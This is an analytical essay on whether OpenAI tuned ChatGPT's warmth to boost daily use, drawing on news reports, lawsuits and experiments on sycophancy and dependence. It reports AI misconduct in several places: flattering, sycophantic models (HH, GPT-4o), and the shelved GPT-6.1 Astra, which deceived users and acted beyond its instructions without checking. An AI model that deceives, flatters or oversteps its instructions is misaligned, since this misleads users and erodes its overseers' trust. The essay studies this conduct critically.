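OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback "with expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing," and that this lets it make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable." OpenAI also says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. This is plausible, because a model can be kind while telling someone they are wrong, and OpenAI had been testing for sycophancy since GPT-5. But it had expert testers in April too, and it released HH despite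 their doubts. The spokeswoman didn't say what OpenAI would do if users again liked a model that its experts doubted.

Altman planned to end the code red after releasing a model in January with better images, more speed and a better personality. OpenAI's notes list no new general chat model that month, but they do list a 22 January change to the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, the default model since December, intended to make it "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone. The advertising delay lasted about ten weeks, until tests began on 9 February.

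### Complaints, Google and the daily-user goal

Complaints about GPT-5, competition from Google and the daily-user goal could each explain why OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer. The table shows which of the three already existed at each step. A "yes" means only that the explanation is possible.

| Step | Complaints about GPT-5 | Google's surge | 5% goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 August: GPT-4o returns for subscribers | Yes | Not yet | No |
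| 15 August: GPT-5 becomes warmer | Yes | Not yet | No |
| 14 October: Altman promises a friendlier version | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 12 November: OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 December: Altman declares a code red | Yes | Yes | Yes |

User complaints are the only explanation that fits the timing of every change. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o and, within days, released the first warmer version of GPT-5, about two months before the reported daily-user goal. Google was already a serious competitor, with 450 million monthly Gemini users in July, but the image generator that made Gemini so popular came out a few weeks after GPT-5.

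However, OpenAI may still have cared about usage in August, even without a 5% goal. Turley had been tracking return visits since 2023, and a company listens to complaints partly because unhappy customers leave. Wanting more usage and wanting to satisfy users who complain are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. In April, HH did better on return visits but vocal users hated it, and OpenAI withdrew it. In the autumn, the two motives didn't conflict, because the people who found GPT-5 cold wanted a warmer model and Turley believed that the coldness was holding ChatGPT back. Either motive would have given OpenAI a reason to make GPT-5.1 warmer.

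Competition with Gemini explains OpenAI's urgency better than it explains ChatGPT's warmth. Gemini had gained users with a popular image generator and then a model that scored well on tests, and neither success depended on Gemini being warmer than ChatGPT. OpenAI responded directly by releasing GPT-5.2 on 11 December and a new image generator five days later. According to the Journal, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. But Kahn and colleagues report that Simo told reporters the model had been in the works for months and its timing was not directly related to the code red.

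Given the same delay between planning and release, the October goal is unlikely to have prompted the work on GPT-5.1. Altman was already promising a new personality "in a few weeks" on 14 October. The goal could still have affected the final version, since OpenAI can change a model's tone late and quickly, as it did with a new system prompt in January. A manager with a growth target and two finished candidates might also have chosen the friendlier one.

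No published report shows that OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer to win back users, or that its daily-user target changed any particular training decision. The best evidence for a connection is Turley's message, which treated the model's failure to connect with users as part of the problem OpenAI had to solve. He made the point more mildly in public in December, writing in an X thread quoted by Axios that OpenAI's focus was to "continue growing" while making ChatGPT "feel even more intuitive and personal." Both statements suggest that he expected a more personal ChatGPT to help it grow, but they don't show that OpenAI chose a particular version because it brought people back.

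OpenAI was also trying to grow in ways unrelated to ChatGPT's tone. In October, it extended ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, from India and Indonesia to almost 100 countries. On 3 November, it began offering eligible customers in India a free year of Go, which allows more messages than the free plan. It also brought Pulse, which prepares a personal briefing once a day for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, from phones to the web. A daily briefing gives people a more direct reason to return every day than a warmer tone does, though few people had access to it.

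The public evidence suggests that OpenAI began making ChatGPT warmer because users complained, and that by November it had another reason to continue, which was that it wanted growth. The critics would be right about GPT-5.1 if OpenAI's records showed that it chose the model over a colder candidate with equally good answers because more people came back to it. If the records showed instead that users rated GPT-5.1's answers more highly, OpenAI's account would look better, though people can also rate flattery highly.

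### How the tone changed in 2026

GPT-5.2 Instant was supposed to keep GPT-5.1's friendlier tone, but people disliked it for opposite reasons. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that devotees of GPT-4o found it cold, partly because of added safeguards against the kind of relationships they had formed with the older model. Others thought it treated them like patients, because it told them to take a breath and assured them they weren't broken when they had never suggested they were. According to Entrepreneur, some canceled their subscriptions over this "therapy-speak."

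OpenAI made GPT-5.2 more conversational in January, made it "more measured and grounded" on 10 February, and replaced it with GPT-5.3 on 3 March. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says that GPT-5.2's tone could feel "cringe" and that it made unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. In its example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2's answer begins by telling them they're not broken, while GPT-5.3's begins with how common the problem is.

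The example shows that sympathetic wording is not the same as warmth, because a model can use caring phrases so automatically that people feel managed. It also complicates the theory that OpenAI was adding emotional language to keep users attached, since here the company removed some. But the complaints had come with cancellations, so the more considerate choice was again also good for business.

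A later update, the March revision of GPT-5.3, also cut teasing phrases. GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default on 5 May, used fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and emojis. These changes probably shorten some conversations, but that wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of daily users.

Personalization has more potential to bring people back. GPT-5.5 could make better use of past chats, files and a connected Gmail account, at first only for Plus and Pro subscribers on the web. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) says free users began getting the improvements on 9 June, with a smaller set of past chats. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that the changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT. Someone planning a wedding might return because ChatGPT remembers the guest list, and might find it harder to switch to Gemini for the same reason. OpenAI let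 users see which memories had shaped an answer and delete them.

OpenAI still wanted ChatGPT to be pleasant. On 24 June, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant again and described the model as "more fun to talk to," according to Android Authority. The detailed notes mostly concern understanding what people want and adapting when they object to an answer. When GPT-6 came to ordinary chats in October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) emphasized interactive answers, such as calculators and diagrams, and did not mention warmth.

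Less evidence is available on whether these models also became more sycophantic. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an announcement that lists sycophancy among the things the 28 May update improved. But this is OpenAI's description of its own product, and release notes about tone don't measure how often a model endorses a bad idea.

The outside tests that the Times describes were about mental health rather than flattery in general, and they covered GPT-5 before GPT-5.1 was released. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found an improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to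 chatbots. These results are encouraging for GPT-5, which users called cold. Researchers would have to run the same tests on the warmer models, ideally with both the Default and Friendly styles, to find out whether they kept the improvement.

### Did use recover?

"Recover" may be the wrong word, because it is unclear how far use had fallen. Kahn and colleagues cite figures from the web analytics firm SimilarWeb showing that visits to ChatGPT's website fell almost 3%, from about 6 billion in October 2025 to 5.84 billion in November. But November is a day shorter, and visits per day were essentially flat, at about 194 million in October and 195 million in November. Visits to Gemini grew by 14% over the same period, or about 18% per day. It is bad news for OpenAI that a smaller competitor grew quickly while ChatGPT's traffic stayed flat, but that is different from users leaving in large numbers.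 These figures also exclude people who use the apps.

By January, Friar was reporting record numbers of daily and weekly users. Weekly users then grew by roughly 2% a month until late July, compared with 8% or 9% in the months before GPT-5. If OpenAI hoped a warmer ChatGPT would restore its earlier growth, it was disappointed. But any change in tone was unlikely to do that, since at 8% a month, 800 million weekly users would become 1.6 billion in nine months.

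The totals can't show how much GPT-5.1's warmth helped, because in the six weeks after its release OpenAI also introduced a shopping assistant, a new image generator and GPT-5.2, and many Indian customers were trying Go for free. Comparing people who had GPT-5 with people who had GPT-5.1 during the same days would be much more informative. OpenAI routinely makes such comparisons before a release, but it has not published return rates for these two models.

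## Did OpenAI accept lower use for the sake of safety?

Changes that OpenAI expected to reduce ChatGPT's use are evidence that it did not always put growth first. It made a small change of this kind in August 2025, when it began reminding people to take breaks. These reminders shorten sessions when people follow them. Larger changes are stronger evidence, especially if OpenAI expected to lose something valuable and kept to its decision after losing it.

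### The restrictions of August 2025

In the fall of 2025, Friar reportedly told investors on a private call that new restrictions on ChatGPT's content had reduced engagement. Alex Heath broke the story in his newsletter, Sources, citing someone on the call. According to a summary of his report, TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025), Friar was asked why data from research firms, which had reported that ChatGPT's growth was stalling, looked worse than OpenAI's. She first questioned the firms' data. The headline refers to growth, but the summary says she then acknowledged a slight decline in time spent after the restrictions took effect in early August.

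The reported concession was therefore about time spent, not the number of users. This fits OpenAI's published figures, which show weekly users growing nearly as fast in the two months after the restrictions as before them. The restrictions may still have contributed to the later slowdown.

The account depends on one anonymous person, but it is plausible. A chief financial officer has little reason to invent bad news for investors, and could get into legal trouble for misleading them. It is less clear that the restrictions caused the decline. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in the same week, and people may have spent less time with the new model because it seemed cold or because it answered faster.

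The remark is awkward for OpenAI because the company had written that same August that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. By that standard, a slight decline just after it introduced break reminders was good news, and Friar could have presented it that way. According to the digest, she mentioned the decline only when someone pressed her about growth. This suggests that OpenAI tracks time spent and that its investors care about it, but neither would break the company's promise not to judge success by time spent.

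Loosening the restrictions to win back the lost time would have broken OpenAI's promise. TBPN Digest interprets OpenAI's plans as an attempt to do this, because Friar also said that limits for adults would loosen from December. But Altman had already announced in October that limits would loosen, and the reason he gave was that they made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many people. The two motives are hard to separate, since people who enjoy ChatGPT less will usually spend less time with it.

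OpenAI kept adding safeguards that autumn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it began searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that parents could get an alert if their child described plans to hurt themselves. It also planned a more restrictive model for teenagers. By January 2026, it was using software in most markets to predict which users were under 18. This probably reduced use among teenagers, but OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had introduced age prediction to support a version of ChatGPT for adults. Identifying teenagers would let it relax the rules for everyone else.

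### The adult-content plan

The most controversial part of the loosening was a plan to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had prohibited outside developers from using its technology for adult content since 2021, after the dispute over Replika. Altman told critics of the new plan that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). After Altman had announced the feature, the company told the Times that it would ask its new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being.

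OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In February the company was still testing it, and Simo described it on Heath's podcast. According to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*, she said it was not pornography and would let adults have emotionally intimate conversations without constant refusals. Simo considered attachment to AI inevitable but distinguished it from dependency. She said ChatGPT now blocked answers that encouraged people to have a relationship only with AI. OpenAI would have had little reason to add that rule if it were interested only in return visits.

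Simo also doubted that attachment was always harmful. She called that assumption "a very privileged position," because it usually came from people with plenty of friends, and she had asked her team to study whether it was true.

In late March, OpenAI shelved the adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors, and advisors. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product. TechSpot reports that the company also said it was refocusing on other products. OpenAI had given the same reason for closing Sora earlier that week.

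All of these reasons may be true, but only the research into attachment and the objections based on users' welfare would make this a sacrifice for safety. Replika's history suggests that intimate conversations bring people back, so OpenAI probably gave up some regular use, although it did not rule out the feature permanently. Investors' opposition suggests the feature might have been bad for business anyway, for instance by damaging the company's reputation. The episode is better evidence that employees, advisers and investors could stop Altman's plan than that he put safety first.

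### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The Journal reported that officials privately said the model's harms were hard to contain, but OpenAI didn't mention harm in its announcement. It cited low use and wrote that newer models now had the warmth and creativity people had liked in GPT-4o.

Low use is a believable reason for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and two smaller models the same day, and GPT-5.1 in March, only four months after its release. But OpenAI announced the retirement one day before a court hearing on whether to combine lawsuits over ChatGPT, many of them about GPT-4o. Its lawyers probably would not have wanted it to write that the model was dangerous, so we can infer little from its silence about harm. The plaintiffs' lawyers say their lawsuits forced the company to act.

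The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and told the Journal that most involved GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 15 months and far more people used it than its successors, so this doesn't show that it was more dangerous per user. But together with the model's known sycophancy, these cases gave OpenAI a good reason to want people to switch.

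Retiring GPT-4o put few of OpenAI's users and little of its revenue at risk. *Sources* estimates that the 0.1% of users who still chose the model came to roughly 800,000 people. Meeting the 5% goal required at least about 10 million more daily users, so even if all of GPT-4o's users had quit ChatGPT, the loss would have been less than a tenth of that increase. They made up a larger share of revenue than of users, because they all paid at least $20 a month. Together they paid at least $190 million a year, or about 1% of OpenAI's revenue at the time.

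Most of them probably stayed, though some left. A Texas teacher named Brandie canceled her subscription and moved her AI companion's memories to Claude, where she paid $130 for Anthropic's top plan. OpenAI lost customers like her, but it no longer had to maintain an old model in ChatGPT or answer for new harms to the people using it there.

OpenAI gave up much more in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for everyone. Subscribers soon got GPT-4o back, but free users, about 95% of ChatGPT's audience, never did. GPT-5 pushed back more against delusional thinking, but it disappointed people who had enjoyed GPT-4o's praise. If OpenAI expected those people to return less often, it made a serious sacrifice.

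OpenAI probably didn't expect the backlash, at least not on such a scale. Heath attended a dinner with Altman and other OpenAI leaders that month and thought the backlash had obviously surprised them. Still, some employees credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users, so they had reason to think a less flattering model might bring people back less often. A forecast of return visits made before GPT-5's launch would show whether the company had considered this.

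OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to outside developers, and business customers could use it in their own custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. People who use the model for work such as sorting invoices are unlikely to become emotionally attached to it. But Replika had also been an outside developer, so someone could build another companion app on the model that OpenAI's officials had found hard to contain.

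### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

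OpenAI gave up more by canceling GPT-6.1 Astra than it had with GPT-4o, because GPT-6.1 Astra was a new model that people wanted. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, so OpenAI still had an up-to-date model to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision left OpenAI without an upgrade for some weeks, during which competitors could have gained ground.

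In April 2025, OpenAI released HH despite its testers' doubts. A year and a half later, it canceled a stronger model weeks before its planned launch. That cancellation is the best evidence that a model's bad behavior can stop a release at OpenAI.

But the two models had very different faults. HH flattered people, and many of them liked it. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is unpleasant to work with and could lose a business money, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no public case of OpenAI rejecting a model for flattering users after it did very well with them in a trial, which would be a closer parallel to HH.

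The decision also followed formal tests. OpenAI's promise after HH went further, since it covered faults that only a tester's impression had revealed.

### What the lawsuits allege

By November 2025, the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. These are only the cases the reporters found, so they can't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway.

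OpenAI's own analysis suggests that many more people were at risk. After GPT-5's release, the company's safety team studied a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another estimate was that 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Many people with signs of psychosis or mania would have had them without a chatbot. But mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

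The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died. His parents' original complaint, filed in August 2025, alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it sent its deepest sympathies to the family and was reviewing the filing. It admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and promised to improve them and to make emergency services easier to reach.

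In October 2025, the family's lawyers changed their accusation against OpenAI from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, according to TIME (2025). To succeed, they will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* bases this accusation on changes to ChatGPT's rules. It alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly replaced the refusal with an instruction to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or quit the conversation. The new rule also prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm, and the complaint argues that the model could not reliably follow both instructions. In February 2025, it alleges, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content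 and instead told the model to take extra care.

The lawyers connect the second change with a rise in Raine's use of ChatGPT, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. They also report a tenfold increase in messages that mentioned self-harm.

A court can check the dates and wording of the rules more easily than it can establish OpenAI's motive. The lawyers argue that the company saw refusals as interruptions that shortened people's sessions, but OpenAI could have changed the rule out of concern that a flat refusal would leave a desperate person feeling rejected. In this part of the complaint, the lawyers quote the instructions but no internal messages about why OpenAI wrote them. The rise in Raine's use also has more than one possible explanation, because a person whose condition is getting worse may turn to ChatGPT more often under any rules.

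The allegation has only a limited connection to daily-user targets. Raine was already using ChatGPT dozens of times a day in January, so he probably counted as one daily user both then and in April, and his additional chats would not have helped OpenAI meet such a target. He also subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, so those chats used more of OpenAI's computing power without bringing in more money from him. OpenAI might still have benefited from long conversations if they kept people subscribing, and the lawyers argue more broadly that emotional reliance helped the company dominate the market and raised its valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion.

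Other families make similar claims. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate their cases with the Raines' so that one judge could manage them all. The Journal counted 13 cases, but the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists 12. Murphy left out the thirteenth because he had received no proof of proper notice, but he allowed the parties to raise it with the trial judge. The order is procedural and contains no finding about whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

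OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while Raine's father opposed it. The order paused every case until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had already asked for a pause.

State governments then joined the litigation. Florida sued in June 2026, and its Attorney General accuses OpenAI of trading on users' data and safety to raise its market value. Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

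The number of lawsuits makes the evidence look more independent than it is. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. The families' petition for coordination and the Raines' amended complaint come from different law firms, but they list the same supposedly addictive features in almost the same words: memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, a push for longer conversations and constant availability. Repeating an allegation in several courts lets more judges test it but doesn't add evidence for it.

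In its filings in the coordinated cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" instead of a product, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The distinction matters because several of the families' claims, such as defective design, depend on product liability law. In a Florida case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, a federal judge rejected a similar argument for claims about specific design features. AI companies may also argue that the law that protects websites from liability for other people's content also covers them, or that a chatbot's answers are protected speech.

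Those arguments could end a case before a jury considers why OpenAI changed its rules. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible. If their cases go forward, the most useful evidence would be what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another before the changes of May 2024 and February 2025, including whether anyone mentioned session length or return visits.

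## Does a daily return show that ChatGPT is useful?

OpenAI's case for counting return visits depends on the claim that people come back because ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to."

Suppose Ruth runs a bakery and opens ChatGPT every morning to plan her flour orders and write to suppliers. Paul opens it every night to ask whether the flutter in his chest means heart disease, though his doctor has examined him and found nothing wrong. ChatGPT tells him much the same, he feels better for an hour, and the next night he asks again. He would like to stop but can't. Ruth and Paul each count as one daily user, and Paul may click thumbs up more often than Ruth.

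ChatGPT could give Paul kind, accurate answers every night, without flattering or misleading him, and still keep his habit going.

Return visits are still some evidence of usefulness. If all of a company's users were like Ruth, it could treat the daily count as a rough score for quality. How much OpenAI can rely on that count depends on how many of its users resemble Paul, and on whether its changes to ChatGPT bring people back by helping them or by making it harder to stay away.

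### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The librarians who shorten loans to get more visitors are a crude example because they do it knowingly, but the law can also apply when everyone is honest.

Suppose OpenAI builds many versions of a model, and some bring more people back than others. They differ for two unrelated reasons: some give better answers, and some flatter more. If both effects follow bell curves, the average share of a version's lead in returns that comes from better answers is:

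σᵤ² ÷ (σᵤ² + σ_f²)

Here σᵤ is the typical spread between versions due to usefulness, and σ_f is the spread due to flattery. While nobody is trying to raise returns, the versions may hardly differ in flattery. If σᵤ is 3 points and σ_f is 1 point, usefulness accounts for 9/10 of a lead, so about 4.5 points of a 5-point lead come from better answers.

A target gives staff a reason to experiment with praise, tone and follow-up questions, so later versions differ more in those respects. If the spread due to flattery grows to 4 points, the share of a lead that reflects usefulness falls to 9/25, so usefulness accounts for only 1.8 points of the same 5-point lead. The daily return figure becomes a much poorer guide to usefulness, even though users have not changed and nobody has cheated.

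Daily returns are still some evidence of usefulness, because the winning version gives somewhat better answers than average. The two causes may also overlap, because a student might learn more from a friendly explanation than from a curt one. The damage depends on how strongly flattery draws people back and how badly some daily users are doing, and researchers have studied both.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

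OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on two papers about ChatGPT and emotional well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a four-week experiment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) adds a survey and an analysis of real conversations.

In the experiment, 981 people completed 28 days with GPT-4o. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes every day. This in effect made everyone a daily user, so the trial is useful for seeing how much daily users can differ.

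The researchers randomly assigned each person to talk to ChatGPT by text, by voice with a professional manner, or by voice with a more expressive and engaging manner. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

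The four outcomes, measured by questionnaire, were loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence, and problematic use. Emotional dependence covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

People's daily time with ChatGPT averaged 5.3 minutes and ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who spent more time ended the month worse off on all four outcomes, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores, age and gender. Each coefficient in the table is the difference in final score associated with one more unit of daily time.

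| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient on daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

Links this strong would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. The largest was with emotional dependence. Phang and colleagues also sorted participants into ten groups by total time. The heaviest users worsened by a statistically significant amount on every outcome except loneliness.

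However, the researchers did not assign how much people used ChatGPT, so the link doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the harm. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for starting scores removes differences present on the first day, but not those that arose later. Causation could also run both ways, as it seems to for Paul, who goes to ChatGPT when he is worried and stays worried as a result.

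Random assignment would normally provide firmer evidence, but here the results are hard to interpret. People assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, 42% more than people who typed. For a given amount of time, they were also 0.11 points less emotionally dependent. But the voice itself increased the time people spent, so a comparison that holds time constant doesn't show whether the voice made people more or less dependent overall.

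One result was that emotional dependence rose more steeply with daily time among people with impersonal topics than among people who could talk about anything. A history full of practical questions is therefore weak evidence that a person is not dependent, which makes a user like Paul harder to recognize from the subjects he discusses.

Every group in the trial used a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and offered $100 for finishing, but more than 60% did not finish. If people who were becoming uncomfortable with ChatGPT were more likely to quit, the results understate the harm. Dependence was low early on, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

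The survey's results were milder. In November 2024, 4,076 users of Advanced Voice Mode, which allows spoken conversation in real time, answered a pop-up questionnaire on ChatGPT's website. Of these, 1,743 were "power users" who had ranked among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend or to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of each group held either view. People chose whether to answer, and voice users may not be typical of people who type.

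Phang and colleagues then used software to look for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, in the conversations of about 6,000 power users. Most of these people rarely or never showed any given cue, while a small number showed some cues in more than half of their conversations. This partly supports OpenAI, because most of its heaviest voice users did not seem to use ChatGPT for emotional reasons. But it also means a company can't identify struggling users by heavy use alone.

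### Do people go back to a chatbot that flatters them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict with someone in their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. According to an earlier draft of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one version had to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable," and the other had to treat them as the opposite.

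People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of 0.61 on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and thought its answers were better. But they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

In a second experiment, people read a single reply to an invented dilemma instead of having a conversation, and again their stated likelihood of returning rose by 13%. A friendly, humanlike style did not make people significantly surer that they were right. The harm to judgment came from the reply's endorsement, not its tone, which bears on OpenAI's distinction between warmth and sycophancy.

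In the live conversations, people praised the flattering version as objective or fair about as often as the other one, so asking users whether they found ChatGPT helpful would not have exposed the problem. Someone who returns because of the flattery may sincerely believe it is because the advice is good.

The 13% figure probably overstates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was an AI that disapproved of what the person had done, and some people may have been avoiding that disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval.

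In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order, and then choose the one they would most like to continue talking to. About 33% would have chosen each AI if all three had been equally appealing, but 54.6% chose the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice.

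Of these people, 45% preferred a different style, but a company that picked one default by majority vote would give them the flattering version too.

The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those given an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Users of the flattering AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. The researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

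That trial also roughly tested whether flattery keeps people coming back. About 84% of the people who talked with an AI completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. But the researchers paid people to finish, so everyone had a reason to return regardless of the AI's manner.

A longer experiment suggests that liking a chatbot and wanting to go back to it don't always go together. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They used Llama, Meta's freely available model, and adjusted its internal activity so that its replies either encouraged a relationship with the user or discouraged one. The encouraging replies included jokes, claims of having feelings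 and expressions of interest in the user, a style related to flattery but distinct from it.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who used those models felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. They did not find the models more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better after a month.

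Kirk and colleagues classified participants by how their liking and wanting changed. Both increased in 45% of people, as one would expect if the AI was doing them good. In 23%, liking fell while wanting grew, which is roughly Paul's situation. The researchers estimated that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

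These proportions are approximate. The researchers measured wanting once a week by how sad people felt when conversations ended, so a few bad days could put someone in the wrong group. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

Still, the experiment suggests that a company testing a relationship-seeking model for only a few days would measure its appeal when people like it most. A month-long trial would correct for that if the company asked people how much they liked the model. Counting return visits over the month might not, because the desire to go back outlasted much of the enjoyment. Turley's preference for long-term retention assumes that people eventually leave a product that isn't good for them, and this finding casts doubt on that.

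None of these experiments counted people who came back of their own accord. According to the Times, OpenAI's trial of HH did, and it found an increase, but its size is not public. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people whose chatbot use had become delusional. Their conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot falsely claimed to be sentient. These figures measure conversation length rather than return visits, and romance may simply come up in conversations that were going to be long anyway.

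Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people a flattering or a neutral version of ChatGPT, letting them use it as they pleased for several months, and paying them the same whether or not they came back.

### Practical uses and rival chatbots

The best support for OpenAI's premise is what people do with ChatGPT. In 2025, OpenAI's economists and outside researchers, including David Deming of Harvard, published the working paper "How People Use ChatGPT." According to the HBS AI Institute, they used a representative sample of about 1.1 million conversations, which software sorted without any researcher seeing the content of the messages.

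The sorted messages were mostly ordinary requests. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something or complete a task in 40%, and expressed views or feelings in 11%. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and tutoring or teaching alone made up about 10%. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the picture was "more wholesome and practical than I expected."

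Given these figures, flattery is unlikely to be the main reason people use ChatGPT. Most people seem to use it for practical tasks, such as translating a letter, where praise is little help. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%, but this category includes recipes and homework, so the increase is weak evidence of dependence.

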